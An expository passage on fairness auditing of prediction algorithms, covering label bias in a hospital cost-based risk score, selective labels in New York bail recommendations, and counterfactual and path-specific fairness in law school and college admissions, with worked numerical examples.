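*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is reliable and well measured. The health data that would have exposed the problem are harder to get, since an insurer may hold bills and diagnosis codes but no laboratory results. According to *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025), biomedical auditors often have outcome labels for only a small part of their data, so they can easily miss differences between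 groups.

### Why switching race finds nothing

As with COMPAS, the algorithm has no race field for a test to switch, and adding one that the algorithm ignored would not change its predictions. The test also holds the previous year's claims fixed, and a patient who had trouble seeing a specialist already has fewer specialist bills in those claims. A result of zero would be correct about the software's inputs, but the fault lies in the developer's choice of what to predict.

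Experiments that change a signal of race have a similar limit. In a 2020 essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus warn that these experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of a complex trait are as easy to change as a name.

Giving the algorithm patients' race can widen the health gap between Black and white patients with the same score. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) trained cost models on synthetic records that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the confidential originals. When race was not an input, white patients with scores at the 55th percentile cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race widened the gap in chronic conditions, even though it equalised costs, which looks fairer. Black patients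 cost less than the model without race predicted from their claims, so the model with race gave them lower scores.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, offer a rule that explains this result. When a label stands in for the true outcome, designers should exclude any input that, after adjusting for the other inputs, correlates with the label and the true outcome in opposite directions. Race seems to fit here, since being Black is associated with lower spending but more illness. Fitting the model with race and then averaging over it, the repair used for the hiring model, would stop the score from using race, but low past spending would still count as a sign of low need.

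Auditors could try changing proxies for race instead of race itself. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) examines a language model that rates the urgency of emergency patients. The model rated patients as more severely ill if they arrived by ambulance. White patients were more likely than equally ill Black patients to arrive that way, so the model could favour them even without data on race. Changing the recorded means of arrival shows that it affects the model's ratings.

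But the auditor has to know which entries to change. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a diagnostic that moves suspected proxies towards a reference group's average and records how the predictions change. On synthetic data with known causes, it classified all 144 controlled cases correctly. Given the wrong proxies, it missed all 48 cases in which the model was the source of the disparity, and its output gave no warning. At the hospital, even changing the right proxy could mislead the auditor, because Black patients' average spending was higher than white patients'. Moving Black patients' past costs to the white average would probably lower their scores.

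### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models without race, changing only the label the models were trained to predict. The table shows the share of each outcome accounted for by the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores, and the proportion of those patients who were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
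|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The model trained on chronic conditions identified almost as much avoidable cost as the model trained on total costs, and its high-risk group had nearly twice the proportion of Black patients. It predicted total cost less accurately, but that matters only if the programme should target total cost.

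The 26.7 per cent is still well below the 46.5 per cent in the swapping simulation. The simulation chose patients by the conditions they turned out to have, whereas a working model has to predict them, so 46.5 per cent measures the disparity but is not a realistic target for enrolment.

The hospital's doctors made little difference to the share of enrolled patients who were Black, which was 19.2 per cent. It would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had chosen at random among people with the same scores, and 26.9 per cent if it had chosen those predicted to have the most conditions at each score.

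The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. Obermeyer and colleagues report that the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions.

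Two recent studies support the change of label, though both revisit this case rather than test new clinical models. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare labels before training a full model. The method estimates how many records a small neural network needs to learn the patterns in each group's data. For patients classed as high-risk by total cost, the estimates for Black and white patients differed by nearly 40 per cent, which suggests that the label had selected different kinds of patients. When the label was chronic conditions, the estimates did not differ significantly. The comparison needed only 1,024 records. However, the method measures how similar the selected groups are, and a label could select similar groups without measuring need well.

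In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the synthetic records to examine where the commercial cost score goes wrong. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction, 1.35, nearly matched the observed average of 1.36. But the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions for patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records, and too many for healthier patients.

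This affected Black patients in two ways. A larger share of their records were in the underestimated group (49 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for white patients), and within that group the score underestimated their conditions by 0.61 more than it did white patients'. Fixing the first problem requires better predictions for very sick people of any race. The second remains even among patients with similar medical records.

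Modenesi and colleagues then trained two otherwise identical models, one on cost and one on chronic conditions. The cost model underestimated Black patients' conditions by about 0.6 more than white patients', compared with 0.13 for the conditions model. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions relative to men's by 0.73, while the conditions model showed no such gap. Training on cost can therefore disadvantage one group and favour another, so an audit for race alone would miss part of its effect.

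### Whether health records are any fairer

A count of chronic conditions also depends on the health system. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists underdiagnosis and barriers to access among the sources of bias in medical labels, and *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* adds that diagnoses can depend on clinicians' judgement and local resources. If poor access lowers both spending and diagnoses, replacing spending with a count of diagnoses might reduce the bias without removing it.

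The objection does little to weaken the original finding. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness than white patients, the true difference at the cut-off is larger than the recorded 4.8 against 3.8. The laboratory results also support the finding, and they depend less on a doctor's opinion. But they exist only for patients who were tested, and instruments can be biased too. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups.

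The objection is stronger against the remedy. A model trained on recorded conditions will learn to predict low need for people with undiagnosed illnesses. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that an audit against a recorded outcome cannot detect bias in that outcome, so the real gap in their health model could be larger than the small one they found remaining.

Mhasawade and colleagues argue that to do better, an auditor needs at least one unbiased label, meaning one that is unrelated to race among people with the same true need. If Black and white patients with the same score had the same distribution of true need, they would also have the same distribution of any unbiased label, because race could affect that label only through need. A racial gap in an unbiased label at a given score therefore proves a gap in true need, though a noisy label can hide such a gap. Choosing an unbiased label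 takes medical knowledge that the data can't supply.

"Need" is also hard to define. The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most, which is a question about potential outcomes. Cost and illness are both proxies for that benefit, but the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones whom extra appointments would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume they are.

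Sometimes the label can come from asking patients directly. Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, describe a model that reads knee X-rays. Some groups of patients report more pain than others whose X-rays doctors have graded as equally severe, and this had suggested that the cause lay outside the knee. When researchers trained the model to predict reported pain instead of the doctors' grade, its assessment of the same X-rays accounted for much of the gap. People may differ in how they report pain, but their reports do not depend on whether a doctor knew what to look for.

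## Bail recommendations in New York City

A court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which the outcome is recorded only for people who received one of the two possible decisions. Banks have the same problem with loans, because they observe repayment only for applicants they approved.

New York City's bail judges spend a few minutes on most cases, shortly after the arrest. By law, they are supposed to release most defendants while limiting pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ends. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained an algorithm to make hypothetical recommendations in 595,186 cases that 268 judges heard between 2008 and 2013. It predicts misconduct from 38 facts about a defendant's charge, criminal record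 and age, but not from race, ethnicity or sex. It recommends release for anyone whose predicted risk is below a threshold, which Arnold and colleagues set so that the algorithm would recommend releasing 73 per cent of defendants, the same share that the judges released.

The algorithm's recommended release rate was 8 percentage points (11 per cent) higher for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This disparity made up about three quarters of the raw 10.4-point gap in recommendations (77 per cent in the working paper's abstract, 76 per cent in the version published in 2021).

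### Mistakes that never reach the records

Suppose a court has 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and we somehow know who would commit misconduct if released.

| Misconduct if released | Recommendation | White, all | White, released by judges | Black, all | Black, released by judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Release | 48 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| No | Detain | 12 | 12 | 24 | 4 |
| Yes | Release | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
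| Yes | Detain | 30 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | | 100 | 75 | 100 | 55 |

The algorithm recommends release for 80 per cent of the white defendants who would cause no trouble (48 of 60) and 60 per cent of the Black defendants who would cause none (36 of 60). Overall, it is right about 78 white defendants and 66 Black defendants. But the court can check only the defendants its judges released. Among them, the algorithm recommends release for 80 per cent of the harmless white defendants and 90 per cent of the harmless Black defendants (36 of 40), and its accuracy is 71 per cent for white defendants and 75 per cent for Black defendants. The algorithm therefore looks slightly better for Black defendants in the court's records, although it is much worse for them. Judges detained 20 of the 24 Black defendants whom the algorithm had wrongly flagged, so nobody found out that those 20 would have caused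 no trouble.

Equalising the recorded error rates would not solve this. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019) shows that in many settings, a model with equal error rates on observed outcomes will still have unequal error rates on potential outcomes. Statistical parity avoids the problem because it does not use outcomes, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. The problem also affects measures of accuracy. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that a company that tests its system only on observed outcomes could misjudge whether the system is accurate enough for the European Union's AI Act.

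### Extrapolating from lenient judges

If a judge released all her defendants, the court would see what each of them did after release, which would solve the problem. No judge in New York does this, so Arnold and colleagues estimate what such a judge's records would contain.

1. A rota assigns judges to shifts in each courthouse, and defendants appear before whoever is on duty. Judges who work comparable shifts therefore see similar groups of defendants.
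2. Some judges are much more lenient than others, and many release a high share of the people they see.
3. For each race, the researchers plot every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released. Suppose three judges release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of Black defendants, and the misconduct rates among those released are 34, 36 and 38 per cent. Extending the line to a release rate of 100 per cent gives a misconduct rate of 40 per cent. Because the judges see similar defendants, this is an estimate for all Black defendants, including those in detention.
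4. They repeat the exercise for a second quantity, the share of released people who both had a release recommendation and committed misconduct.

Let μ be a group's average misconduct risk, ρ the share of the group who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm recommends releasing, and a the share of the group whom it recommends releasing. The court can compute a directly, because the algorithm gives a recommendation for everybody. Then the share with a release recommendation is:

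Among people who would commit misconduct: ρ / μ

Among people who would not: (a − ρ) / (1 − μ)

Arnold and colleagues report μ and ρ for each race, and the other figures below follow from their published averages.

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended (a) | 78.4% | 68.0% |
| Would commit misconduct if released (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct, and release recommended (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
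| Release recommended, among people who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Release recommended, among people who would not | 85% | 83% |

About 39 per cent of all defendants would commit misconduct. Weighting the two differences accordingly gives the headline result:

0.39 × 16.5 + 0.61 × 2.5 = 8 points

Most of the disparity therefore concerns people who would miss court or be rearrested if released. The algorithm recommends releasing a much larger share of the white defendants in this group than of the Black defendants. Among people who would do neither, the difference is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Equal opportunity covers only those people, so an auditor who checked only that criterion could have missed the disparity.

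The same averages can make the algorithm look lenient towards Black defendants. Of the people it recommends releasing, about 31 per cent of the Black defendants and 29 per cent of the white ones would commit misconduct. Of those it recommends detaining, the figures are 70 and 56 per cent. Error rates and predictive values conflict here as they did in the COMPAS case. When average risks differ between groups, even a well-calibrated algorithm will usually show some disparity between defendants with equal potential for misconduct. Arnold and colleagues deliberately count such accurate statistical discrimination as discrimination. This has some legal support, since bail judges may not treat a protected group worse even when group membership predicts misconduct. But the 8-point disparity is not evidence of prejudice or of an error in the algorithm.

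The result also holds for a simple regression based on a widely used pretrial tool, which produced a disparity of 6.7 points out of a raw gap of 9.1. The missing outcomes mattered less than in the invented table. When Arnold and colleagues used only released defendants, the estimate was only 1.2 points lower. One reason may be that New York's judges released nearly three quarters of defendants. The error could be larger in a court that detained more people.

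### What the estimate assumes

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) apply the same approach to judges. They attribute 4.2 points of a 6.8-point gap in release rates to unequal treatment of people with equal potential. Those 4.2 points are about half the algorithm's disparity at the same overall release rate. They also state their assumptions and test most of them.

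| Assumption | What would break it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Within a courtroom and shift, cases reach judges almost at random | Lawyers or police steering cases to particular judges | Judges' leniency is almost unrelated to defendants' recorded characteristics |
| Judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people | Bail terms or a stern warning changing how people behave after release | No direct test is possible, but research in a similar setting found no separate effect of bail amounts |
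| Court and time shift release and misconduct rates in the same way for every judge and both races | A judge who is lenient only at night or only in one borough | Separate estimates for each borough are similar |
| The trend among real judges continues up to a release rate of 100 per cent | Risk rising sharply among the last people a judge would release | Three curve shapes put the algorithm's disparity between 7.9 and 8.6 points |
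| Misconduct is what the law tells judges to prevent | Judges having other lawful aims, such as preventing violent crime above all | Results for judges are similar with missed court dates alone, the only risk New York law told judges to consider |

The method does not require a theory of how judges decide or an assumption that they all rank defendants in the same order. The third assumption is less well supported than the table suggests. When the researchers let each judge's leniency change over time, the estimates stayed similar but became too imprecise to rule out a disparity of zero.

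Readers are most likely to distrust the extrapolation assumption, but without it the records put only loose limits on average misconduct risk. Judges released 76.7 per cent of white defendants, and 26.6 per cent of those released committed misconduct, or 20.4 per cent of all white defendants. The average risk for white defendants is therefore between 20.4 per cent, if none of those detained would have committed misconduct, and 43.7 per cent, if all of them would have. The limits for Black defendants are 23.1 and 53.6 per cent.

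If white risk is the estimated 34.6 per cent, Black risk would have to be 51.6 per cent for the judges' disparity to disappear. That 17-point difference is nearly twice the estimated 9 points. Without extrapolation, using only what can be learned from judges with a 90 per cent release rate, the judges' disparity lies between 4 and 7 points. These checks are reassuring about μ, but the algorithm's disparity also depends on ρ, which requires a separate extrapolation.

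Many lenders and employers don't assign cases at random. They could predict the missing outcomes with a model, as *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* does, but the audit then depends on the accuracy of those predictions. They could instead assume that the decision reveals nothing about the outcome beyond what is in the file, but bail judges would violate this assumption whenever they acted on something they noticed at the hearing. Liu and colleagues show that an auditor sometimes needs neither the predictions nor the assumption. When accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means statistical parity, they can test whether an existing algorithm could be among the best available under some way of filling in the missing outcomes. If it couldn't, they construct an alternative that improves accuracy for both groups without widening the gap between them, whatever the missing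 outcomes are.

### Which effect is causal

A detained defendant cannot miss a court date, and Arnold and colleagues assume that a detained defendant cannot be newly arrested either. The average risk μ is therefore the average effect of release on misconduct, and they can estimate it because judges are assigned almost at random. They then compare recommendations for Black and white defendants with the same potential outcome under release. They do not estimate what would happen if a defendant's race were different.

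In the first section's terms, the 8 points measure a departure from counterfactual equalised odds. Release is the "no intervention" baseline here, as that term is used in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020).

This disparity can differ from the effect of race on the decision. Suppose a score puts everyone under 25 at a 50 per cent risk of misconduct and everyone else at 30 per cent, and the Black defendants happen to be younger for reasons unrelated to their race.

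| | White defendants under 25 | Black defendants under 25 | Average score, white | Average score, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct | 24 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 42% | 46% |
| Would not | 18 of 60 | 30 of 60 | 36% | 40% |

Black defendants score 4 points higher than white defendants with the same potential. Despite this disparity, race has no effect on the score, because a Black defendant would have had the same age, and so the same score, had he been white.

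If a programmer subtracts 4 points from every Black defendant's score, the averages at equal potential become identical, so the disparity is zero. But changing a defendant's recorded race from Black to white then raises his score by 4 points.

*Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020) proposes a related criterion, principal fairness, which classifies people by how they would behave if detained and if released. In an invented example, a judge detains 80 per cent of the people who would offend in either case and 50 per cent of those who would offend only if released. These rates are the same in groups A and B, but the first type is more common in group A. Among everyone who would offend if released, the judge therefore detains 66 per cent of group A and 62 per cent of group B, and a test like the one in New York would show a disparity. The two criteria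 coincide if nobody can offend in detention, though Imai and Jiang report that some people in their own court data did.

### Removing race differences from the inputs

The programmer's subtraction resembles a method that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, propose for linear scores, the usual kind in pretrial risk assessment. For each input, let Γ be the average difference between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and let β be the weight the score gives that input. Then:

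Score gap at equal potential = Σ Γβ

In the age example, the share of people under 25 is 20 percentage points higher among Black defendants than among white defendants with the same potential. Being under 25 adds 20 points to the score, so the gap is 0.2 × 20 = 4 points. If past policing had given Black defendants more convictions than white defendants with the same potential, a positive weight on convictions would add to the gap in the same way.

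The method removes each Γ before fitting the score:

1. Estimate Γ for every input. Potential is unknown for detained people, so this step uses the extrapolation across judges again.
2. Subtract Γ from that input for every Black defendant.
3. Fit the score to misconduct using the adjusted inputs.

Arnold and colleagues tried this method on 567,687 New York cases with twelve inputs, including age, sex, current charge and prior convictions. Nearly all the inputs raised Black defendants' scores relative to white defendants with equal potential. Together they produced a gap of 2.5 percentage points, or 8 per cent, in a conventional score. The new method reduces the gap to zero by construction, and its average squared error was 12.1 per cent lower than the conventional score's.

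Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch", but the gain in accuracy came from the correction for missing outcomes. That correction alone reduced the error by about 12.5 per cent and left the racial gap almost unchanged. Purging the inputs then reduced accuracy very slightly. Purging also worked without randomly assigned judges. When the researchers estimated everything from released defendants alone, the remaining gap was 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The guarantee covers only average scores, so some disparity can return once a threshold turns scores into recommendations, although Arnold and colleagues found it relatively low.

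The method raises a legal difficulty because it uses race to score people. In a linear model, subtracting Γ from each input deducts the same number of points from every Black defendant's score, so defendants of different races with otherwise identical files get different scores. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that this could count as disparate treatment, while a conventional score could be open to a claim of disparate impact. The repair for the hiring model avoids the disparate treatment problem, but it would leave any gap that arises because an input such as prior convictions differs by race among people with equal potential.

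### Whether equal potential is a fair standard

Black defendants' estimated risk of misconduct is 9 points higher than white defendants'. Comparing people with the same potential for misconduct treats that difference as a legitimate reason for unequal release rates, and it accounts for the 2.5 points of the algorithm's raw gap that the study does not count as discrimination. But discrimination in housing and employment may have caused some of the difference in risk. Suppose a man would miss a court date because he has no stable address, and landlords had turned him away for being Black. Under this method, he is compared with a white man who would also miss court, and detaining both does not count as discrimination.

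Arnold and colleagues accept that their measure holds earlier discrimination fixed, and that a disparity of zero would not show that bail decisions are free of its effects. They defend the measure on the grounds that it isolates a disparity that bail policy could reduce. This focus is reasonable for a court, which cannot change the housing market at a bail hearing, but it is less satisfactory for judging whether the defendant has been treated fairly.

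As in the COMPAS case, new arrests depend on policing as well as conduct, so the study may overstate Black defendants' risk and understate the disparity. Missed court dates are less prone to this error, and Arnold and colleagues found a similar disparity in judges' decisions when they counted only those. But an earlier injustice can still cause a missed date. Correcting for that would require estimating how race affected the potential outcome itself, and the random assignment of judges provides no information about that effect.

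## Law school admissions under counterfactual fairness

Unlike the measure used in New York, counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction would have been the same had the person's race been different, along with its earlier effects on their schooling and test scores. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define this in symbols:

P(S(x) = s given X = x, W = w) = P(S(x′) = s given X = x, W = w)

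S(x′) is the score after an intervention sets the attribute to x′. Both sides of the equality concern the same people, whose actual attribute is x and actual record is w. The equality must hold for every score s and every alternative x′.

### One applicant in two worlds

Suppose a law school wants to predict applicants' first-year grades from their LSAT, the American law school entrance test. In this invented example, Black applicants (X = 0) score 30 on average and white applicants (X = 1) score 38. The school assumes this equation, in which U stands for everything else about a person and has the same distribution in both groups:

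LSAT = 30 + 8X + U

Its race-blind score is 0.05 × (LSAT − 35), on a scale where an average student gets 0. Naomi is Black and scored 35 on the test, so her predicted grade is 0. To check whether that prediction is counterfactually fair, the school takes three steps:

1. Infer her background variables from her record. Her U is 35 − 30 = 5.
2. Change the attribute, setting X to 1 and leaving U alone.
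3. Recompute everything that depends on X. Her LSAT becomes 38 + 5 = 43, and her predicted grade becomes 0.05 × 8 = 0.4.

The race-blind score fails because it would have been higher for Naomi if she were white. A score of 0.05 × U passes because it gives her 0.25 either way. Kusner and colleagues prove that any score built only from variables that the attribute does not influence is counterfactually fair.

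But the school cannot observe U and must infer it from Naomi's race and LSAT score. A white applicant who also scored 35 has a U of −3 and a fair score of −0.15, which is 0.4 below Naomi's. An auditor who changed only the recorded race would therefore find a direct effect of 0.4 in favour of Black applicants. This direct effect exactly cancels the indirect effect through the LSAT, and counterfactual fairness restricts only the sum of the two.

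### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues applied the idea to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. It records each student's race, sex, LSAT score, undergraduate grade-point average (GPA) and average grade in the first year of law school. They assumed that race and sex influence all three results, and so does an unobserved variable K, which they call knowledge:

X → GPA, LSAT, Y

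K → GPA, LSAT, Y

Every observed result in this graph depends on race and sex, so a fair model can't use any of them directly. Kusner and colleagues tried two alternatives. "Fair K" estimates each student's knowledge from the graph and predicts first-year grades from that estimate. For "Fair Add", they made the stronger assumption that race and sex add fixed amounts to a student's GPA and LSAT, as in Naomi's equation. This model subtracts those amounts and predicts from what remains. The table shows each model's error (the square root of the average squared error) on the fifth of the students held out of the training data.

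| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race- and sex-blind | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | What remains of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors are only 5 and 6 per cent larger than the full model's, but the table omits the error from predicting the same average grade for everybody. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of the full model's predictive power the fair models keep.

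The loss of accuracy arises because race affects first-year grades in the assumed graph. When the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, a model can be fair without losing accuracy. In another example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else. A linear model that uses both race and car colour can separate aggressiveness from race, so it is counterfactually fair and as accurate as possible, whereas removing race makes it unfair and less accurate.

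Kusner and colleagues also tested the two ordinary models by fitting the graph to the data, simulating students with their actual and altered attributes, and comparing the predictions. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, but the blind model's by less. Changing sex made almost no difference to either, because sex had little influence on GPA or LSAT. The test relies on the same graph they used to build Fair K, so it cannot show that the graph is right. They defend this as normal practice for testing a new method.

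The graph's most debatable feature is K, which is assumed to have the same distribution in every racial group. If worse schools have left some groups knowing less law-relevant material on average, the model represents that difference through the arrows from race rather than through K. "Knowledge" here therefore means something closer to how well a student has done compared with others of the same race and sex.

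Later work has reduced the loss of accuracy. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) adjusts a finished model's predictions instead of restricting its inputs. For Black and white students in the same survey, its error was 1.054, compared with 1.086 for Fair K in that set-up. Its remaining unfairness was 0.009, about a tenth of that of another method with similar accuracy. Its fairness guarantee still depends on a valid causal model.

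A fair prediction also may not reduce unfairness in students' later results. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) used the law school data to simulate students who adjust their knowledge in response to the prediction. With a counterfactually fair predictor, the gap between students' later results and the results they would have had with a different protected attribute stayed about as large as before.

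### Models that the data cannot tell apart

Suppose race and LSAT scores are associated only because both depend on where a family lives. A causal graph with this structure can reproduce the association just as well as Kusner and colleagues' graph. But race then has no effect on LSAT scores, so a model that predicts from the LSAT alone satisfies counterfactual fairness, which it did not under their graph.

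Agreeing on the graph doesn't settle the matter, because the equations can differ too. Suppose that half of Black applicants score 25 and half 35, while half of white applicants score 33 and half 43. The school admits Black applicants with 35 and white applicants with 43. Two equations fit these facts:

| | Naomi's score as a Black applicant | Her score as a white applicant | Would the school still admit her? |
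|---|---|---|---|
| What helps in one world helps in the other | 35 | 43 | Yes |
| What helps in one world hurts in the other | 35 | 33 | No |

Changing race alters no decision under the first equation and reverses every decision under the second. Even an impossible experiment that assigned race at random could not distinguish the two equations, because it would show the decision for each person under only one race. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) states more generally that equations that give the same result for every intervention can give different counterfactuals for individuals.

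The second equation is absurd as a description of a whole population, but milder versions are not. For example, a scholarship reserved for Black pupils would raise Naomi's score in only one of the worlds. Kusner and colleagues accept that the equations are conjectures, to be revised when new data contradict them. They suggest requiring approximate fairness under several rival models at once. The choice of counterfactual also matters. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applied criteria that do not rely on intervening on race to four predictors of law school grades, and found that they can have different implications for which model to use.

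### Permitting some paths

Even with the right equations, removing every effect of an attribute may be a mistake. In *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification*, Beigang (2020) describes a government department that predicts accident rates before issuing driving licences. A severe visual impairment makes people worse at driving, so a prediction based on driving ability violates counterfactual fairness, but few people would call it unfair. Beigang proposes that an attribute may affect the prediction by no more than it affects the real outcome. Plečko and Bareinboim's rule for permitted paths is similar but requires the two effects to be equal.

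Path-specific fairness takes a different approach and forbids the attribute's influence along some causal paths only. Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser (2018) and Silvia Chiappa (2019) were among those who developed it. Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate it with a college where race influences educational opportunities, which affect the admission test in two ways:

X → opportunities → preparation → test → D

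X → opportunities → test → D

The college may accept the first path, because preparation matters for a degree, and reject the second, which could reflect test coaching or cultural bias in the questions. To isolate the second path, an analyst changes race, lets the change reach the test directly through opportunities, and keeps preparation as it was. Nilforoshan and colleagues' simulation uses these equations, with random variation added to each:

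opportunities = 1 for the advantaged group, 0 for the disadvantaged group

preparation = opportunities

test = 50 + 4 × opportunities + 4 × preparation + opportunities × preparation

A disadvantaged applicant whose random terms are all zero scores 50. Changing her race along every path raises her score to 59, and changing it along the forbidden path alone raises it to 54. Path-specific fairness requires that the 4 points from the forbidden path not affect her chance of admission, but it allows the other 5 to affect it.

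### The accuracy lost for each path

A college that must decide which paths to forbid may want to know what each decision costs. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure this with the path-specific excess loss:

Excess loss = error of the best model without the path − error of the best model with it

Plečko and Bareinboim's rule for permitted paths applies to the effects that remain. The accuracy lost by removing one effect depends on which others have already been removed, and the direct, indirect and spurious effects can be removed in six orders. They average the loss for each effect over all six orders, so that the three averages add up to the total accuracy lost by removing all three effects.

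The analysis of the COMPAS data measured accuracy by how often a model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender. Removing the indirect effect of race, through criminal record and current charge, reduced accuracy by about 12 per cent. Removing the spurious effect, through age and sex, reduced it by about 6 per cent, and removing the direct effect barely changed it. The gap between groups narrowed by about 5 per cent when the indirect effect was removed and 3 per cent when the spurious effect was removed. Removing the spurious effect therefore narrows the gap more for each unit of accuracy lost (3/6 compared with 5/12), although that alone does not make the spurious path the more objectionable one.

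These losses of accuracy depend on a strict meaning of "remove". In Plečko and Bareinboim's introductory linear example, a model with no direct or indirect effect must ignore the mediator. Under that rule, a law school could not use the LSAT at all. Naomi's fair score kept the part of the LSAT that was not due to race by letting a direct effect cancel an indirect one. Requiring only that the two effects sum to zero could never reduce accuracy more than requiring both to be zero, and would usually reduce it less.

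### Policies that nobody would choose

The most serious criticism of these constraints is that they can harm the people they are supposed to help. Nilforoshan and colleagues show that causal constraints can leave a college with both fewer graduates and fewer students from the disadvantaged group than it could otherwise have had.

Suppose a college has 150 places for 200 white and 100 Black applicants. If admitted, 80 per cent of applicants with high test scores would graduate, compared with 40 per cent of those with low scores.

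| | Applicants | Admitted by lottery | Admitted by an alternative policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, high score | 100 | 50 | 95 |
| White, low score | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Black, high score | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Black, low score | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| Black students admitted | | 50 | 55 |
| Graduates | | 88 | 114 |

Anyone who wants more graduates, or more graduates and more Black students, prefers the alternative to the lottery. Economists call the lottery strongly Pareto dominated, meaning that there is a feasible policy that everyone concerned prefers to it. Yet counterfactual fairness can require the college to use the lottery.

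To see why, suppose that every applicant might have had either a high or a low score had their race been different. Let the applicants with the best chance of admission be Black applicants with high scores, and let that chance be 90 per cent. As white applicants, 80 per cent of them would have had high scores and 20 per cent low ones. Fairness then requires:

0.8 × (chance for white, high score) + 0.2 × (chance for white, low score) = 90%

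No applicant's chance of admission exceeds 90 per cent, so both white groups must have a chance of exactly 90 per cent. Black applicants with low scores would have belonged to one of those groups had they been white, so their chance must also be 90 per cent. Everyone therefore has the same chance, which must fall to 50 per cent to fill exactly 150 places. If the college also recorded applicants' age, and race did not influence age, the college could admit people by age but still not by test score.

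This lottery theorem requires that the constraint hold among applicants with identical records, and that any applicant could have had any other test result in the counterfactual world. It applies only to rules based entirely on recorded data. Kusner and colleagues' definition also allows a score to use background variables, but a real college has to estimate those from the same records.

A second theorem shows that, for almost every possible population, a policy is strongly Pareto dominated if it satisfies counterfactual equalised odds, path-specific fairness or conditional principal fairness (principal fairness among people with similar characteristics). "Almost every" means that exceptions exist but are as rare as a dart hitting the exact centre of a board.

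The theorem assumes that people agree on whether each applicant is worth admitting and on how applicants of the same race rank, and disagree only about how much diversity matters. In the college example, each person's value for admitting an applicant is:

Chance of graduating if admitted + λ if the applicant is from the disadvantaged group

For any bonus λ of zero or more, an efficient policy sets one cut-off for each group on the chance of graduating. With two groups, the college has two cut-offs to choose, and filling the available places fixes one of them. Counterfactual equalised odds requires equal admission rates among people who would graduate, which fixes the other. It also requires equal rates among people who would not graduate, but the college has no cut-off left to adjust. If this last condition happens to hold, moving a few applicants across a cut-off breaks it. Path-specific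 fairness has the same problem because it imposes a separate condition on every category of applicant.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also used the equations in the previous example to simulate 100,000 applicants, a third of them from the disadvantaged group, for a college that could admit half. The researchers calculated the best policy under each fairness criterion, with λ set to a quarter. For every constrained policy, some alternative would have produced more graduates and more diversity. Both counterfactual fairness and path-specific fairness along the direct path from opportunities to the test required admitting every applicant with probability one half.

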